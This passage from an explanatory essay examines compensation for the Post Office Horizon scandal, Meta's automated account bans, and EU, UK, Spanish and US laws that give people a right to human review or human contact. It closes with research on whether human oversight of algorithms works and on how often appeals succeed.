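By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.731 billion in compensation for Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department had settled 87% of the claims received. The average payment was at most about £124,000 per claimant, but losses ranged from tens of pounds to people's homes, health or liberty. About £387 million of the total had gone to people with overturned convictions by the end of July, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon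 financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

The largest scheme, for people who had shortfalls but no conviction, closed to new applications on 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*. The scheme for people with convictions will close on 31 July 2027. Close relatives can register for a separate scheme, which should begin processing claims early in 2027.

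Many claimants in the largest scheme accepted a fixed sum of £75,000 instead of having their losses assessed. The government announced in May 2026 that those who thought they were owed more could seek an appeal without risking the money they already had. On 21 October, it said an independent review for them would open in November.

Some claimants can't produce any records of a shortfall. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* says that they must still show that one probably occurred, but may sometimes need less evidence than usual to do so. From late October, claimants the scheme has turned down for lack of evidence can ask for an independent review. A postmaster who put her own cash into the till twenty years ago may need this review, because her payment made the account balance.

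## Legal rights to human review and human contact

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Camille Hanson it would delete her accounts for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband, who live in Portugal, had nearly a million followers and used the accounts to run a business teaching English. She appealed by clicking a button, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Users like Hanson often struggle to reach anyone at Meta, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report. British postmasters could at least call a helpline about their shortfalls, though calling it achieved little.

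Several laws now try to give people in this position access to a human. They differ in whether they provide an indicator of an output's reliability, an alternative channel, or protection for people who refuse an output.

### Banned accounts and automated appeals

By the summer of 2025, more than 500 people had complained to the BBC about bans they considered wrong, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation without telling them which post was to blame. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether the software had misjudged her age, or her friend's, in a photograph of them in bikini tops, but she could only guess and so had nothing specific to argue against.

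A Chicago teacher told CBS News that Meta rejected his appeal within minutes, and that it was "clearly not done by a person" (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). He then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises customer support, and still got no help. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault in Toronto, including one that was 20 years old, and that she could reach only chatbots.

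A human reviewer may spend only a few seconds on each file, so a quick rejection does not prove that software decided the appeal. In March 2026, Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its experts still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, after The New York Times asked about five banned accounts, a Meta spokesman said that older AI tools had banned all five. He said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations.

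If that is right, the new tools would wrongly ban 870 people where staff would have wrongly banned 1,000. That is a good reason to let software make the first decision, but the 870 still need a way to show that Meta made a mistake.

Meta investigated the five accounts and concluded that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two. One of these belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. She sent identity documents, complained to consumer agencies and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta restored her account only after the newspaper raised her case. Meta said the ban was correct because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules.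 Rodney needed somebody to listen to her explanation and look at the logins.

A human reviewer can also make the wrong decision. The BBC understands that in June 2025 a moderator reviewed the ban of a former teacher in London and upheld it. At the end of July, Meta restored his account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled on a banned account for the first time in June 2026. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist with violence. More than 750 people had sent in comments, many about their own bans, but the Board has no authority to hear their appeals. The Board also recommended that Meta let users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritise human review in borderline cases. McConnell, a member of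 the Board, describes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* constantly hearing from people "desperate to find a human being".

On 2 December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case, about an account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. A human had reviewed the picture, and the user had not appealed. Meta chose both cases and referred them to the Board. Neither covers what happens to someone who appeals against an automated ban and can't reach a person.

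### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

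Article 22 lets people request human review, but it does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so it offers little protection to someone who can't wait.

The word "solely" also leaves a gap. Suppose a bank employee sees that an applicant's credit score is below the bank's minimum and rejects her loan application. The bank can argue that a human made the decision, and the credit agency can argue that it only supplied a number. The applicant may have no right to challenge the calculation that determined the outcome.

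The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that a German consumer could not get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, and wanted to know the logic behind it. SCHUFA argued that the harm came from lenders' independent decisions. The court rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The National Law Review explains that the score need not trigger a refusal automatically, as long as a poor score rules the person out in practice.

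According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the ruling requires the credit agency, and not just the lender, to comply with the article. That matters because the agency has the data and the formula. A lender that knows only the final score can't explain it, much as a Post Office interviewer without Fujitsu's records could not explain a shortfall.

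The same reasoning could apply beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection authority noted after the ruling that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. An employer who interviews only the applicants a program ranks highest might be drawing strongly on the ranking, even if a manager signs every rejection letter.

But the ruling did not ban credit scores, and it set no figure for "strongly". A lender could have its staff consider an applicant's savings and job history as well as her score. If this sometimes leads them to lend to people with poor scores, the score is one piece of evidence among several. But if they record the extra information and always follow the score, the score still decides the outcome. An applicant can't easily tell which kind of lender rejected her. The court also left the German court to decide whether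 German law contained a valid exception, as another article in the National Law Review reports.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A Robodebt recipient with a similar right could have learned that the department had divided her annual pay by 26.

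For Hanson, much would depend on whether losing an account counts as a "similarly significant" effect. She has a strong argument that it does because she earned her living from the account, whereas someone who used Instagram only for holiday photographs would have a weaker one.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

That question does not arise under the EU's Digital Services Act, which expressly covers the suspension and closure of accounts. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A platform must give reasons for a ban and disclose whether it used automation. It must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Article 20 requires it to decide them under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

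So software may ban an account on its own but may not reject the complaint without human supervision. The word "supervision" is ambiguous. One platform might have an employee read each complaint in full, while another has one watch a queue of automated rejections and open one occasionally, and both would claim to comply.

A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. РБК-Украина's *Ваш аккаунт в Instagram могут заблокировать без объяснений*, a Ukrainian news report, explains that the platform usually pays and must cooperate, but does not have to follow the result. The user can still go to court. Hanson could probably have used such a body because she lives in Portugal, although Meta had told her she could not request another review. Rodney and Ault, in the United States and Canada, had no such right under EU law.

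According to the same report, the German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025. The most common were about restrictions on accounts and services without adequate reasons. The regulator opened 26 proceedings.

A right to complain is of limited use if users cannot explain what happened. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or provide supporting evidence. Meta denied that it had breached the Act. If the Commission is right, a person in Rodney's position in the EU could complain but could not mention the logins from Singapore. Even a conscientious reviewer would have only the information the software had, and might well reach the same conclusion.

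### Article 14 of the AI Act and its postponement

These laws are mainly for people subject to a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is for the reviewers. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it.

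Awareness alone may not help much, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed many of its wrong directives. Another part of the Act may help more, because it requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A reviewer with authority can correct a mistake once she sees it. But the Act sets no minimum time for each case and does not expressly stop an employer from giving staff poor ratings for departing from the output too often.

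The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This gives better protection if the two do work separately, but a second person who can see that the first agreed with the software may confirm the match without checking it.

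The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring and recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary account moderation is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have helped Hanson even if it had already applied.

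### What counts as human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026.

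The test makes it harder for an organisation to escape the rules by having an employee press a button to approve the software's decision. However, the Act also lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must inform the people affected, hear their views, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK has in effect replaced a general restriction on automated decisions with a duty to provide a remedy afterwards, so whether people are better off depends on how well that remedy works.

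Under both the UK and the EU versions, a person's involvement in a decision can remove the customer's right to human review. Suppose an insurer's software rejects a claim, and an employee reads the file for ten minutes before confirming the rejection. Her involvement was probably meaningful, so the decision was not solely automated, and the customer loses the specific right to have a person look at it again. This is reasonable if she did the job well, but if she made the sort of mistake that the Greek teachers made, the customer would have been better protected had nobody looked at the claim.

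### Reaching a person by phone

Some laws and proposals address the simpler problem of customers being unable to reach a person. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These companies may not rely entirely on automated systems, and customers can ask for a person. The average wait must be under three minutes for 95% of calls. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

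In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans in August 2024 for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button. In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill is partly about protecting call-centre jobs. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025.

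These measures let people reach a human, but they don't guarantee that the human can change anything. In the *Little Britain USA* sketch, the mother is already talking to a person, who reads her the computer's answer. Another agent who saw the same screen and had no power to correct the record would also have to refuse her, even if more politely.

Security is also an argument for making accounts difficult to recover. A thief can claim to be the owner, and an agent eager to help might believe him. Automated support has the same weakness. Infobae reports that hackers exploited Meta's support chatbot in May 2026 to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A good support channel must therefore properly check who is asking. This takes time and money that a three-minute target for answering calls does not provide.

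### Protecting the reviewer

Of the laws discussed here, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 most directly protects people who refuse to follow an algorithm's output. It covers people who get their work through apps, such as drivers and delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The company must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems and give them the authority to override decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority.

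That last rule addresses what naviHealth's former case managers described. A reviewer whose manager threatened her job because she overrode the software too often could cite the rule, but she would still have to prove that the overrides were the reason for the threat. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive does not cover staff who review insurance claims or social media accounts.

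App drivers had already tested Article 22 in court. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. A court can therefore examine a company's claim of human review. But the drivers had to go to an appeal court to establish what had happened inside the company, and most people who lose an account will not do that.

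### Whether human oversight makes matters worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by software alone, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that their involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, because they tend to follow wrong advice and often override good advice.

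He also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can reassure critics that an official will check the output, and nobody then has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official. UnitedHealth told its critics that doctors make every decision to refuse payment, which shows how useful such an assurance can be to an organisation, whether or not it is accurate.

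The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls the official's position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can protect the system instead, by absorbing the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it.

An invented example shows how an employer can create such a position without intending to. A platform receives 10,000 appeals a day against account bans. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 2,500 hours a day, or about 357 people working seven-hour days. If they spend one minute on each, 24 people are enough, so the platform hires 24. In one minute, a reviewer can read the accusation and glance at a few posts, but she can't investigate a login from Singapore. The platform has kept its promise that a human will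 decide every appeal, and the reviewer's name is on any decision that turns out to be wrong.

The reply to Green is that reviewers perform better under better conditions. Time, records and discretion, for example, may have helped workers at the Allegheny hotline catch wrong scores. European data protection authorities have long asked for similar conditions. Their guidance on Article 22 requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

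Green's position is compatible with this, because he does not want governments to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with a public review of both. So the disagreement is mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. Laws such as Article 14 rest on the assumption that oversight will work if the organisation arranges it properly, while Green would require the organisation to prove this in advance.

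His rule may delay an improvement if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace, because it demands proof that reviewers can catch the remaining ones. It would be sensible to demand more proof where a mistake does serious harm and is difficult to reverse. For example, a false accusation of child exploitation is more harmful and harder to reverse than the mistaken deletion of a joke.

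Testing reviewers need not be very expensive. A platform could slip some bans it knows to be wrong into its appeals queue, then count how many its reviewers overturn. It would also need to include some correct bans, since a reviewer who restored every account would otherwise get a perfect score.

### How often complaints succeed

Reversal rates are easier to find than tests of this kind. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans naviHealth worked for, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. Software did not make all of these decisions, and KFF's figures do not separate the ones that involved it.

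Multiplying the two rates gives

0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 9.6%

so fewer than one in ten denials ended in a reversal. Appeals worked very well for the people who used them, but nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged. Some of those patients will have had weak cases. Others may have been too ill to appeal or assumed that they would lose.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies certified under the Digital Services Act, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions overturned the platform's original decision. But this figure includes disputes that users won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

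A low reversal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The original decisions may have been good, or the software that reviews appeals may have the same faults as the software that made those decisions. If both misclassify adults in swimwear as children, for example, the appeal will uphold the original error.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A regulator could learn more by reviewing a random sample of bans, as the inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials, because the sample would include people who never found the appeal button or who gave up after the chatbot closed their case.
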